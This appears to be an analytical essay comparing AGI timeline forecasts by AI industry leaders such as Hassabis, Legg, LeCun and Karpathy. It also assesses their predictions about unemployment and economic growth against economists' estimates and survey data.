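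The October window closes before the window he gave in March 2025 opens, so he has clearly brought the date forward. The change looks smaller when measured from the Paris answer. There he gave even odds by the end of 2030, which is already close to what he said at Stanford, and the middle of the October window is less than two years before that date.

His reasons are less clear. Hunt (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years* that nobody has said what technical progress led Hassabis to shorten his estimate. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) attributes part of his confidence to AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. In May he had called them essentially a practice run for AGI. He also acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology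 more seriously. This is a reason to give less weight to a short estimate that lacks a technical explanation, though it doesn't mean he misstated his dates.

### The Einstein test

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly than most of his peers, as a system with every cognitive ability that any human has shown. At Davos he said this included inventing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and creating a new genre of art, as Picasso or Mozart did. He also included physical intelligence, citing elite athletes. He argues that human brains have done all these things, so a machine that can't do them lacks something that human intelligence has.

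He has proposed an "Einstein test" for the scientific part. Developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

The system would have much to work with. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that, within a small region, gravity can't be told apart from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. The system would have to realise that these findings were connected, then find equations that relate matter to the curvature of space and time. Examiners could check the result, because the right equations account for Mercury's extra shift and predict that the Sun bends starlight twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911.

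The test is attractive because the system can't have memorised the answer. Ordinary commercial models can't take it because they were all trained on text about general relativity. A developer would have to train a new model only on old text, which is a small fraction of the usual training data. If that model failed, the cause might be too little text rather than too little imagination. If it passed, the developer would still have to show that the training data included no later textbooks and that the questioners, who know the answer, had given no hints. The test also doesn't measure artistic or physical skill.

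### The abilities he has called missing

Hassabis has named several abilities that AI would need before it met his definition:

- **Continual learning.** A person who starts a new job keeps learning on it, but an AI model's underlying knowledge stays fixed after training. In early 2026 Hassabis said that this problem "has not been cracked yet", as Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, reported.
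- **Memory.** Models lose track of information over long conversations and tasks, even when they can take in a great deal of text at once.
- **Consistent reasoning.** Models that solve hard mathematical problems still make elementary logical mistakes. Hassabis listed this, along with memory and continual learning, in an interview in April 2026.
- **Asking the question.** At Davos he said that coming up with a theory or hypothesis was "much much harder" than solving a problem somebody else had posed. He thought that "one or two missing ingredients" might be needed.
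- **Physical skill.** He said in the same week that robotics was still "way off" the standard of human athletes.

He does not call any of these solved in the reports on the October interview. He may expect researchers to solve them within three years, or he may think some matter less than he did in January. His definition may also have become easier to meet. Kanchwala and Hunt both describe his October standard as the full range of human cognition, and neither mentions physical skill. If he has dropped that requirement, part of the change in his dates reflects the new definition rather than progress.

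Marcus shares the definition Hassabis gave at Davos, and he concludes from the same missing abilities that AGI won't arrive this decade. Hassabis could answer by saying which of those abilities researchers have since made progress on.

The scientific results of November 2026 bear on only one item on the list. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude doesn't meet Hassabis's standard, because he said at Davos that solving an existing conjecture was not enough. A paper of 25 November comes closer, in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, working with GPT-6 Astra, proposed a new mathematical approach to combining gravity with quantum theory. But physicists are still debating the theory, according to Inc. Russia, and Chandrasekaran worked on it himself, while the Einstein test requires the system to find the theory independently.

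### Legg's forecast

Legg formed his view of AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, so algorithms that could use both would become increasingly valuable. Researchers would look for such algorithms and probably find them. During the 2020s they would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually make AGI possible.

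In 2023 Legg told TIME that more than two decades earlier he had predicted a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028, and that he had not changed his mind. But in his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. When he then wrote down a full range of probabilities, 2025 was still the most likely year, but the average was 2028 because he gave some probability to the 2030s. He was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. The 2028 date therefore seems to come from 2009, and his original date of 2025 has already passed.

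Carl Shulman, commenting on the post, asked how Legg could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed, including Josh Tenenbaum, a researcher with expertise in both AI and neuroscience. Legg replied that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing power, and that the ones he had asked gave similar estimates. He admitted they were probably a biased sample.

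One of Legg's supporting predictions in that post was that the fastest supercomputer would reach about 10^18 calculations a second by 2020. The fastest machine of 2020 reached a little under half that speed, and another passed 10^18 in 2022. He was close on computing power, but he also wrote that the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms.

By December 2025 Legg was applying the forecast to minimal AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) he said it could be one year away or five, and guessed "probably about two or so". He also described a two-stage test. Testers would first give the system thousands of tasks for which they know typical human performance, and a single failure would rule the system out. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task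 that people can typically do and the system can't. At the time AI still had trouble with continual learning and some visual reasoning, such as counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

On 16 September 2026, Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028 and thought it was too early to say anyone had achieved it, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. On 25 November, he posted that he now put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 above 50 percent, and then posted an estimate of about 65 percent.

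Legg cited no measurements in those posts, such as benchmark scores or results from his own two-stage test. Inc. Russia links the change to that month's results in mathematics and physics, many of which nobody had independently checked. Moving from 50 to 65 percent changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.9:1. By Bayes' rule, Legg must have seen evidence he considered almost twice as likely if minimal AGI is going to arrive on time as if it isn't. A mathematical proof could be evidence of that kind, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can learn a new job or read a diagram.

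The new deadline, "before 2028", is also ambiguous. When Legg said "by 2028" in 2023, he joked that someone would tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, so he was including all of 2028. Read literally, "before 2028" ends a year earlier, on 31 December 2027, which would make his change of mind much larger than 15 percentage points.

The Decoder reported that Legg expected full AGI, which is close to what Hassabis means by AGI, three to six years after minimal AGI. Counting from the end of 2027, that gives late 2030 to late 2033, well within the range Hassabis gave in December 2025, so the two broadly agreed then. If Legg still expects the same gap, Hassabis is now the more optimistic of the two.

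### Fixed dates and moving ones

Legg published his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, so he can't have chosen the date to attract investors to the company or to keep up with its competitors. His forecast can also be checked because its date is fixed, unlike a forecast of "five to ten years" that is repeated every year.

Legg has also become considerably more confident that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, though his figure has stayed at 50 percent. In 2011 he described his forecast as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates, with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. Counted from the end of 2011, the peak is 14 years away and the mean 17. For a log-normal curve the mean divided by the peak equals e^(1.5σ²), where σ measures the spread, so σ is about 0.36. That curve puts about 41 percent of the probability before September 2026 and 57 percent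 before the end of 2028. AGI had not arrived by September 2026, which left 59 percent of the probability, 16 points of it before the end of 2028. The chance of AGI by then should have dropped to 16/59, or about 27 percent, but Legg still said 50.

A forecaster can also have good reason to keep moving a date back. Suppose AGI depends on a breakthrough that is equally likely to come in any year. After each year without one, the expected wait is still the same. Hassabis said in December 2025 that one or two breakthroughs were still needed, so repeating "five to ten years" was consistent with his view. But on that view the estimate should fall sharply only when a breakthrough arrives, and he hasn't said that one did in 2026.

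Legg's consistency doesn't show that he is right. Around the turn of the century, many people predicted when AGI would arrive, and journalists now quote the ones whose dates still look plausible. Legg has also moved from "roughly human level" to the more precise standard of minimal AGI, and it's hard to know whether he would have accepted that standard in 2009.

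## Industry leaders who expect a slower or different path

Some senior people in the industry reject the dates that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis give, or think AGI is the wrong thing to predict. Some of them doubt that systems built on large language models (LLMs) can reach human level at all. Others doubt that these systems are reliable enough to work unsupervised, or that their adoption across the economy, which economists call diffusion, will be quick. It helps to consider these objections separately, because someone can be wrong about the limits of LLMs and right about diffusion.

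| Speaker | Date of statement | Claim | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | January 2025 | LLMs will lose their central place in AI within three to five years | Architecture |
| Andrej Karpathy, now at Anthropic | October 2025 | AGI is about a decade away | Reliability |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2026 | Agents have advanced more slowly than expected | Reliability and diffusion |
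| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | December 2024 | AGI is plausible within five to seven years, but could take ten | Computing hardware |
| Robin Li, Baidu | May 2024 | AGI is more than ten years away | Pace of research |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | February 2025 | The real test is a world economy growing at 10 percent a year | Diffusion |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | August 2026 | AGI has arrived for many tasks, and useful work matters more | Definition |

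### LeCun: models that learn from the physical world

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left to build a different kind of AI at his own company, AMI Labs, where he is executive chairman. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers LLMs a dead end. On 16 September 2026, he told students at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, that LLMs were "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also called LLMs a "dead end" in autumn 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

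LeCun's argument starts from how language models learn, which is by predicting text. This works because there are only tens or hundreds of thousands of possible next pieces of text, so the model can give each one a probability. The next frame of a video has far too many possibilities for that. Most of its detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is also impossible to predict and doesn't matter. A model that tries to predict every pixel tends to produce a blurred average of the possibilities.

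LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the scene instead of the scene itself. An encoder *f* turns what the system sees now, *x*, into a list of numbers, and does the same for what it sees next, *y*. A predictor *g* then tries to get from the first list to the second, given an action *a*. In a simple version, training reduces the error

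‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖²

The encoder can drop the leaves and keep the approaching car. It could also give every scene the same list of numbers, which would make the error zero without the system learning anything, so developers have to add a rule that keeps the lists varied. A system that has learned *g* has a "world model", which it can use to estimate the results of several possible actions and choose the best one before it moves.

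LeCun also argues that text holds too little data. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese account, gives his figures. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of roughly three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or 115 terabytes. By this count, the child has seen about twice as much data as the model was trained on.

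The comparison is less impressive than it looks because most of the visual data repeats what came just before, while text is already a compressed record of what people thought worth writing down. People who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any of this visual data. The figures do show that children and language models learn very differently. A person would need more than 100,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens without a break, and children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that much language.

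In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun conceded that LLMs perform very well at programming and mathematics, because these involve predictable sequences, but said the physical world is much harder to predict. As evidence, he cited the lack of fully driverless cars and of robots that can do a new task without training, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report. He later cited the lack of fully driverless cars in arguing against Musk too.

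His explanation for the success in mathematics has looked weak since November. If Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, its steps would be hard to call predictable. Reasoning models also learn from rewards for correct answers, so they can find solutions absent from their training text.

The concession also limits what his argument implies about dates. OpenAI's automated AI researcher would work mostly in code and mathematics, so OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target even if LeCun is right about the physical world. Such a system might help find the architecture he thinks is missing. His objection applies more strongly to definitions of AGI that include physical skill, as Hassabis's did in January.

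LeCun gave his most checkable date at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, when he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of LLM at the centre of AI systems in three to five years, which means between January 2028 and January 2030. Almost two years later, the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still LLMs, though they could still be replaced in the next three years.

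He has a commercial stake in that forecast, because AMI Labs will be worth much more if world models overtake LLMs. But he was already making the same argument at Meta while it was spending heavily on LLMs, so the stake doesn't explain why he holds the view.

People can agree with LeCun about what current systems lack without sharing his conclusion. Hassabis named several missing abilities in 2026 but still shortened his forecast that October. The two differ mainly over how long those abilities will take to develop and whether researchers can add them to existing models.

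### Karpathy: a decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. According to Fortune, he described his timeline as "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions.

Andrej Karpathy expected a "decade of agents", although Greg Brockman had declared 2025 the year of agents. Karpathy's forecast depended on a demanding idea of an AI agent, which Willison (2025) quotes him describing as "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, by thezvi, summarises his view that companies could not yet hand work to agents in that way because the agents lacked intelligence and context.

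Karpathy's experience with driverless cars also made him cautious. He told Patel that going from 90 percent reliability to 99 percent takes about as much work as going from 99 to 99.9, and so on for each further nine. Long tasks need many nines. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For a task of 100 steps, the results are:

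| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time is impressive in a demonstration but too unreliable to do an employee's job. But the formula assumes that the agent never corrects its mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see a test fail and try again, so it doesn't need to be as reliable at each step as an agent that negotiates a contract.

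Programming is also where Karpathy changed his mind. On 26 December 2025 he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and he compared the changes in his profession to a magnitude 9 earthquake, according to 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026). By March he had almost stopped writing code by hand, and in May he joined the Anthropic team that does the first stage of model training. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) says Karpathy "completely reversed his view" of agents within two months.

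He kept part of his earlier view. Soon after he began leaving most of his programming to agents, he still advised people to watch them "like a hawk" when the code mattered. The Decoder reported that the agents' mistakes had shifted from simple errors to "subtle conceptual errors". Agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, seldom asked for clarification, and wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

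In an October 2026 post, Karpathy tried to explain why people disagree so much about AI. He roughly estimated that 6 billion people have barely used an LLM, another 1 to 2 billion use free chatbots now and then, about 20 million use the best commercial models for technical work, and about 5,000 can use the strongest systems inside AI companies. Those 5,000 see thousands of agents work together for weeks on problems that would have taken leading experts years. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as writing that most professionals, by contrast, "still see only a modest uplift".

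Karpathy thinks AI has improved most where a computer can check the answer and companies will pay well for it. 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, a Chinese account of his post, explains that automatic rewards work for code and proofs, but that a piece of writing or everyday advice can't be checked this way. His explanation fits the results of 2026 better than LeCun's distinction between predictable and unpredictable sequences, because it explains why models advanced so fast in mathematics nobody had done before.

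Karpathy doesn't seem to have replaced his ten-year forecast. It was out of date for programming within months, but his reasons for it still hold for work without automatic checks, and his October post partly supports them. His description of the 5,000 is harder to assess, because it concerns systems that outsiders can't test and he now works for one of the companies that build them.

### Zuckerberg: agents that arrived late

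Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complains that AI agents weren't ready when he reorganised the company around them, but he doesn't object to the architecture of LLMs. In January and February 2026, Meta's executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and worried that Meta would adapt too slowly. In May, Meta laid off about 10 percent of its staff and moved roughly 7,000 others to AI teams.

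On 2 July Zuckerberg told employees that agent development "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected" over at least the previous four months, and that bets on Meta's new structure had not yet paid off. *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, drew on a recording. His remark is unusual evidence because he was speaking privately and against his own interest. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and he had strong reason to tell staff the plan was working.

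But his disappointment concerned only a few months, and he expected Meta to start seeing larger benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

Part of that has come true. Meta launched its Muse agent on 8 September, and by the company's third-quarter results it had more than 10 million users in the United States and Canada. About a quarter used it daily, according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*. People mostly use it for shopping, though, so its popularity is little evidence of whether agents have made Meta's own engineers more productive. The Daily Upside's *Meta’s Muse Is Everywhere and Nowhere in Latest Earnings Result* reports that a shortage of computing power is the main limit on offering Muse worldwide.

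Outside measurements don't show a slowdown in the models. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year earlier (The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, 2026). Zuckerberg may still have been right about his company. A better model doesn't speed up a team until people change how they divide and check the work, and Meta was trying to do that during mass layoffs.

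### Suleyman and Li: longer dates from 2024

Mustafa Suleyman co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg and was running Microsoft's AI division by December 2024. That month, he said he expected AGI to become plausible within two to five generations of AI chips. At 18 to 24 months per generation, he put this at five to seven years and allowed that it could take as long as ten. In February 2026 he predicted that within 12 to 18 months AI would automate most tasks done by people who work at a computer, so he no longer belongs among those who expect a slow path.

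Robin Li, a co-founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, or after May 2034. He complained that AI was improving too slowly, and he wanted developers to build more applications with existing models. Baidu sells such applications, so his forecast suits its business, much as forecasts of early AGI suit companies raising money for larger models.

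Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. He found that most groups had expected slower progress, though AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This counts against Li's premise that progress is slow, but it can't show when AGI will arrive.

### Nadella and Huang: economic results instead of AGI

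Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told Patel in February 2025 that a company declaring it had reached an AGI milestone was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". He proposed using world economic growth of 10 percent a year as the test instead. World output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, and the higher rate would cut the time it takes to double from about 23 years to a little over seven.

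Nadella's test has two advantages over the definitions of AGI that companies use. Statistical agencies measure growth, so no AI company can declare success by itself, and the world economy has never grown as fast as the test requires in modern records, so nobody could pass off a normal boom as AGI. But an economy could have very capable AI and still fail the test. If, over five years, AI doubled the output of industries that make up a tenth of the economy, total output would rise by only about 10 percent, which adds less than two percentage points to annual growth.

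When Nadella proposed the test, the AGI clause in Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI gave Microsoft a reason to discourage declarations of AGI. If the clause has ended, Microsoft no longer has that reason, but the test's merits don't depend on it.

Evidence from 2026 supports Nadella's view of diffusion. A Microsoft report cited by 凤凰网 found that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used generative AI in the second quarter. It was 73.3 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 16.2 percent across the poorer countries of the Global South. These figures include anyone who uses AI at all, so the share who use it for serious work must be smaller.

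Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who does not run an AI company, argues that AI's effects will be slow even in workplaces that have already adopted it. Many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. He expects the same in most office work. AI will do any task that people can specify, but people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and their speed will limit how fast the whole job gets done. This would slow the effects of AI even if Altman and Amodei are right about capability. His argument would fail if AI learned to do the work between tasks too, as Altman and Amodei assume it will in their forecasts for 2028.

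Huang also prefers an economic test, but he uses it to argue that AI has already succeeded. TechRadar's *Forget Skynet, the AI we already have is dangerous enough* discusses his view that what matters is whether AI does useful, profitable work. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that his August announcement of AGI was his second of the year. He resigned from Nvidia in November, but the board reinstated him as chief executive on the 23rd (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).

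Huang had made a more testable forecast in March 2024, when he said that within five years AI would do well on any test people could give it. If the best models still fail even one human test in March 2029, he will have been wrong. Pocket calculators already outperform people at many tasks, so a failed test would not disprove a claim of "AGI for many tasks."

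## Predictions about jobs, economic growth and medicine

Nadella and Huang would judge AI by its economic results, which AI company leaders have also predicted. The leaders disagree most about jobs. Amodei warns that unemployment could reach 20 percent by 2030, while Huang expects companies to hire more people. Most economists outside the industry expect AI to add much less to economic growth than these leaders do.

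### Amodei's unemployment forecast

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Amodei said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. The interview appeared on 28 May 2025, so the five years end in late May 2030. Axios reported that Amodei and others feared employers would first stop opening new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace their remaining staff with AI agents.

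Unemployment that high would be very unusual. The US rate reached 10 percent in October 2009, after the financial crisis, and briefly passed 14 percent in April 2020, when the pandemic closed businesses. It has not reached 20 percent since the Great Depression. In November 2026 it was 4.0 percent, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. In a labour force of about 170 million, a rise to 10 percent would mean roughly 10 million more people looking for work.

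Losing half of entry-level white-collar jobs would barely be enough to raise unemployment to 10 percent. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, counts 62 percent of American workers in management, professional, sales and office occupations. If one in five of those jobs is entry-level, half of the entry-level jobs would be about 6 percent of all jobs. Losing them would raise unemployment from 4 to 10 percent only if nobody affected found other work. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, AI would also have to replace many experienced workers.

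The government publishes the unemployment rate every month, so anyone will be able to check in June 2030 whether it reached 10 percent. But no official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs, and Amodei said only that the job losses and higher unemployment "could" happen. Guive Assadi, whose forecast is on jessicata's list, was more precise in 2025, giving less than a 30 percent chance that US unemployment would stay above 10 percent for any six months of the next five years.

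Amodei repeated the forecast on television in November 2025 but added that the scale and timing of the losses were hard to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. In January 2026 he again gave a range of one to five years (Fortune, 2026). If he was counting from that month, the deadline moves to January 2031.

In May 2026 he sounded more hopeful. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will spend all their time on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal, because cheaper power had more uses.

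Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If each lawyer can handle ten times as many contracts, clients must order ten times as many for law firms to need the same number of lawyers. If clients order three times as many, seven in ten lawyers will have no work. Amodei also said that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that this speed could leave too little time for new demand to develop. By June, Amodei was arguing that lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and he called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

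Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market, and that he didn't expect it to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. His main reason, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is that AI's abilities are uneven. McCrory looked through the Labor Department's list of occupations and found none in which Claude handles every task. He and Amodei could both be right, because McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027, but for Amodei's prediction to come true, unemployment would then have to rise by about six percentage points in less than three years.

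### New jobs, or no need to work

Altman agrees with Amodei that many jobs will disappear. "Jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop," he said in 2023, according to Garicano's opinion article *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*. Altman is more optimistic about what comes afterwards. In *The Intelligence Age* he wrote that a lamplighter who could see today's world would find its prosperity unimaginable. That is true, but the prosperity went mostly to the lamplighters' descendants, and the lamplighters themselves had to find other work.

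Huang disputed Amodei's forecast in Paris in June 2025. He argued that AI would change every job and eliminate some, but that companies hire more people when they become more productive. His forecast about digital employees is also consistent with a large human staff. But Nvidia may be a poor guide to other employers, because demand for its chips has grown enormously. A company that needs a fixed number of payslips each month has no reason to hire more payroll clerks when each one works faster.

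Musk said in November 2025 that work would become optional within 10 to 20 years. The earlier date is November 2035, so nobody can grade this prediction by the end of 2034. He and Amodei may be imagining much the same economy, in which machines do most of the work. People would need another source of income to be able to choose whether to work. Amodei has suggested funding part of it with a "token tax", which would take perhaps 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn each time somebody uses a model.

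Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, expects AI to eliminate jobs but thinks that capitalism is "very good at recreating jobs". He has proposed government help for displaced workers, modelled on American aid to people who lost jobs to foreign trade, though he admits that the aid was too hard to get. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a study which found that the American programme shortened recipients' unemployment by almost four months on average and raised their total earnings by more than $18,000.

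### Growth of 10 percent a year, or 1 percent in ten years

Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10 percent a year and 20 percent of people are out of work. OpenAI expects AI to enable "double-digit GDP growth", which would be at least as fast.

AI can raise output by helping people work faster or by doing their work for them. Neither would easily sustain double-digit growth. Suppose AI doubled the productivity of everyone in the occupations Korinek and Jones count as cognitive over ten years. Wages make up about 60 percent of income, so if these workers earn average pay, they account for about 37 percent of the economy's costs. Doubling their productivity would make the economy roughly 30 percent larger, before counting any extra investment. That would add about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth, bringing the American rate to less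 than 5 percent.

Growth would stay much faster only if AI kept replacing more labour or sped up research. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would do both. In some theoretical models where AI automates production and research, growth keeps accelerating unless something else limits it, because higher output pays for more research, which raises output again.

Korinek and colleagues found that this loop would add little by 2030. Even in their most extreme scenario, faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent, because researchers still have to wait for physical work such as experiments. They think this is probably a lower bound, since their model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up. In that scenario, the economy grows by 15 percent a year in 2030, almost entirely because AI does work that people used to do.

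Most independent estimates for about the same decade are far lower. In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and equipment) by at most 0.53 to 0.66 percent over ten years. He put the gain in GDP at 0.93 to 1.16 percent, according to *GAGI* (2026), a paper on measuring economic welfare. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035.

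Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes its estimate that widespread adoption could, over ten years, raise annual world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth in the countries most exposed to it. The table converts these estimates to approximate extra growth per year.

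| Estimate | Period | Extra growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Ten years from 2024 | 0.1 points |
| Penn Wharton | To 2035 | 0.15 points |
| Goldman Sachs | Ten years | 0.7 points |
| OECD | Ten years | 0.4 to 1.3 points of labour productivity |
| Amodei's scenario | No date | 8 points |

Economists in a recent survey made forecasts closer to the independent estimates than to Amodei's. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5 percent in the years to 2030, about half a percentage point above the usual official forecast. The median AI specialist expected the same.

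The survey also asked what would happen if AI advanced rapidly. In that scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them now. The median economist expected growth in that case of only 3.3 percent a year to 2030 and 3.5 percent by 2050. The AI specialists expected 3.7 percent and 5.3 percent. On average, economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. If it happened, they expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050. They expected AI to cause about half of that fall, a loss of some 10 million jobs.

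Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than of how quickly AI would advance. The economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure as reasons for their modest growth forecasts. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, and just two of the economists came from its group of especially prominent ones.

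### Why the estimates are so far apart

Small differences in assumptions multiply. Korinek and colleagues estimate the gain from AI by multiplying three numbers:

gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those actually done with AI × gain per task

They measure the gain per task as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 0.30 means that a task takes 26 percent less time (*e*^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74). They use the result to calculate GDP and unemployment in three scenarios. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives the unemployment rates for the two larger scenarios.

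| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Time saved per task | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Product of the three numbers | 0.012 | 0.054 | 0.24 |
| GDP in 2030 compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 0.1 points higher | 4.6% | Nearly 12% |

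Each assumption in the extreme scenario is 2.5 to 3 times as large as in the modest one. None of these differences looks outlandish, but multiplied together they make the result 20 times as large.

Acemoglu's estimate has the same structure. He assumed AI would profitably affect about 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.66 percent, the upper end of his productivity estimate. His critics can therefore get a much larger number from the same theory of growth by arguing that companies will use AI for more tasks or that it will save more on each one.

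Adoption is the furthest from what the extreme scenario requires. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. The scenario requires 30 percent by 2030, more than 20 times as much in three and a half years. In late 2025, 18 percent of American firms used AI, but most of them used it for few tasks. The gain per task is also uncertain. An estimate from people's conversations with Claude put it at 1.6, which would save about 80 percent of the time, but the paper starts from about a quarter of that gain because trials in real workplaces have found smaller ones.

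The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios, so it is not a forecast by Anthropic. It still helps in assessing Amodei's forecast, because unemployment reaches his range only in the extreme scenario. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work and creates no new tasks for people, and displaced workers have much more trouble than usual changing occupations. When the researchers asked 10,980 American adults what they expected, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

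### What has happened to jobs so far

Much of the evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns people starting their careers. In "Canaries in the Coal Mine", Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI with those in less exposed jobs. In 2025 they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others, after adjusting for changes that affected a whole firm. Their August 2026 update put the gap at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement.

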